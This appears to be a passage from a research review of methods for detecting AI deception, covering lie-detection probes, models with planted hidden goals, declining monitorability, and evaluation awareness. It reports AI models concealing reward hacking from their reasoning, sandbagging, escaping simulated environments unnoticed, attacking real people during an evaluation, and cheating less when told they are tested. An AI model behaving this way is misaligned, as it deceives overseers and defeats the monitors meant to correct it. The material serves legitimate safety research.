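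DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the overall pattern of feature activity when it made the illegal trade with the pattern when it refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The difference may therefore reflect only whether the model was trading, which was already visible from its actions.

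### Probes trained on falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoided the question of intention by training probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They accepted any of three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model gives a different answer once they remove the pressure to lie, or the model's training required it to learn the fact.

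Most of their data relies on the first kind, because anyone can check the label by reading the transcript. Typically, a model answers a question truthfully or falsely, and the user then asks, "Did you answer accurately?" The data includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies, one of which is false. They used this and other methods to assemble 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain falsehoods, and they estimate that fewer than one label in a hundred is wrong.

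Researchers trained four kinds of probe, from linear ones that read a single token to a small neural network that reads six layers across the entire last exchange. They then tested the probes on situations unlike the training data.

| Test | What the probe had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for AI agents | Steps towards a secret side task, and ordinary steps | 98.7% |
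| BashArena, a larger set of such tasks | The same | 98.0% |
| Politically sensitive questions to Chinese models | False answers and truthful ones | At least 98%, except on the smallest model |
| Eight models with planted hidden goals | False denials of a goal and true ones | 63% to 99.7% |

In the agent tasks, the model had an ordinary job and, in some runs, instructions to do something the user had not asked for. After each step the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best text-based monitors, which are language models that read the transcript and rate how suspicious each step looks, scored 97.7 and 97.6 per cent on the two sets, but they cost far more to run than the probe.

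AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a gap of about one point can conceal a much larger gap at the strict thresholds that overseers would need. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of innocent steps, their best probe on one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the leading text monitor. Even at that threshold, an honest agent that took 500 steps would set off five alarms on average.

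The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The researchers chose this comparison because they expect written reasoning to become less useful. Several commercial models also did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The probes therefore beat monitors that read only actions, but they might not beat every monitor a company could use. The agents were also following instructions that appeared in their transcripts, and a model that had formed its own plan might look different internally.

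The hidden goals are a better test of what only access to a model's internals can reveal. Each of the eight models pursues a planted goal, such as making up citations on AI safety questions, and denies it when asked. The researchers put the same denial to two models, only one of which had the goal. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts looked alike, so no reader could have told which was the lie. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

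Earlier in 2026, Alan Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on seven of these eight models, so these results are a large advance, but they varied with the model's goal. The AUROC was above 90 per cent for five models and about 82 per cent for two. For the eighth, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, it was 63 per cent, not much better than guessing. It rose to 93 per cent when the transcript included an example of the bad behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that, without the example, the model does not reliably believe it has the goal.

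Much of the same information was available without a probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards "No", even when it would have answered "Yes". This method gave a median of 91.3 per cent across the eight models, compared with 90.8 per cent for their most elaborate probe.

One of the eight models shows most clearly what a probe can miss. When its instructions say that the user is a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards an invented company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally for users of the free service. The probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials to business customers while flagging 2 per cent of honest statements. When a free user asked about the same goal, the probe flagged 2 per cent of the model's denials, the same rate as for honest statements. At that threshold,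 the absence of a flag had a likelihood ratio of 1, so an auditor who tested the model as a free user would have learned nothing about how it treats businesses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users and that this persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial would be sincere. They conclude that probing a model before its release may miss the danger if only a particular persona would cause harm. Their probes also do not flag statements that are true but misleading, and a system could do a lot of damage without saying anything false.

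### Is written reasoning still worth reading?

In 2025 Smith and colleagues considered written reasoning a sound source of labels for the models of the time, though perhaps not for later ones. Many companies also monitor this reasoning day to day. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

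AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's pre-release tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

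AISI first measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. AISI sees no sign that this trend will reverse on its own.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning while still working on the problem. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out unprompted.

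In a further test, AISI instructed models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, escaped unnoticed more than three times as often per attempt as any earlier model. The comparison excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed complicated steps.

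Both results suggest that long, complicated misbehaviour is still easier to catch, because it needs more written reasoning or more visible steps. Someone who checks the reasoning or the steps can now miss misbehaviour that needs only a short decision.

Developers report similar trends. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind says that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor. However, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, their written reasoning still revealed the attempt. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully falsified the reasoning itself.

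Training can make deception harder to detect. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It used a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the process that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by about a quarter, while words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often. In a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout.

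That comparison points to the scoring as the cause. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse.

An incident in July 2026 shows a different weakness. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the evaluation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

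Nobody planted this behaviour, so it is the kind of example researchers lack, but it has no label to show whether the model was being deceptive. The model may have been making an excuse, or it may have misjudged its situation while acting and judged it correctly when asked. Either way, its reasoning was readable, and a monitor that accepted the justification would have let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes that everything is simulated.

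### Models that suspect a test

Every method so far relies on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the 96 per cent figure does not show how many of the results are misleading.

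Anthropic has tried to measure from inside the model how awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a second model then rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence links awareness of a test to the audited model's behaviour. A rating of 6 or more means that this awareness influenced a particular choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The method can detect suspicions that the model never writes down.

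But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because the audit's results would still be fairly reliable if the suspicious model merely became more cautious about wording, but not if it avoided serious misconduct only because it expected someone to be watching.

One small experiment suggests a worrying possibility, that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available counterpart of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence had almost no effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated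 in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it tests one added sentence in one artificial task. The drop from 34 to 7 per cent is still too large to ignore. Fable 5.2 had also looked almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other staged tasks, yet on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring it exploited them. A company that relied on the staged tasks alone could have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem.

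### What METR thought the evidence could rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims, because they probably lack strong abilities to act covertly and are very unlikely to have a severe hidden problem that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company bases its claim about hidden problems on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessments of their behaviour. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that problems confined to particular situations may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

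Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic therefore raised its estimate because of misconduct that people had noticed from the outside, not because of evidence from the models' internal activity.

METR examined the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if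 there were one. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. METR agreed mainly because of what the models could not yet do, so its agreement covers the models of summer 2026, and Anthropic would need a different argument for much more capable ones.
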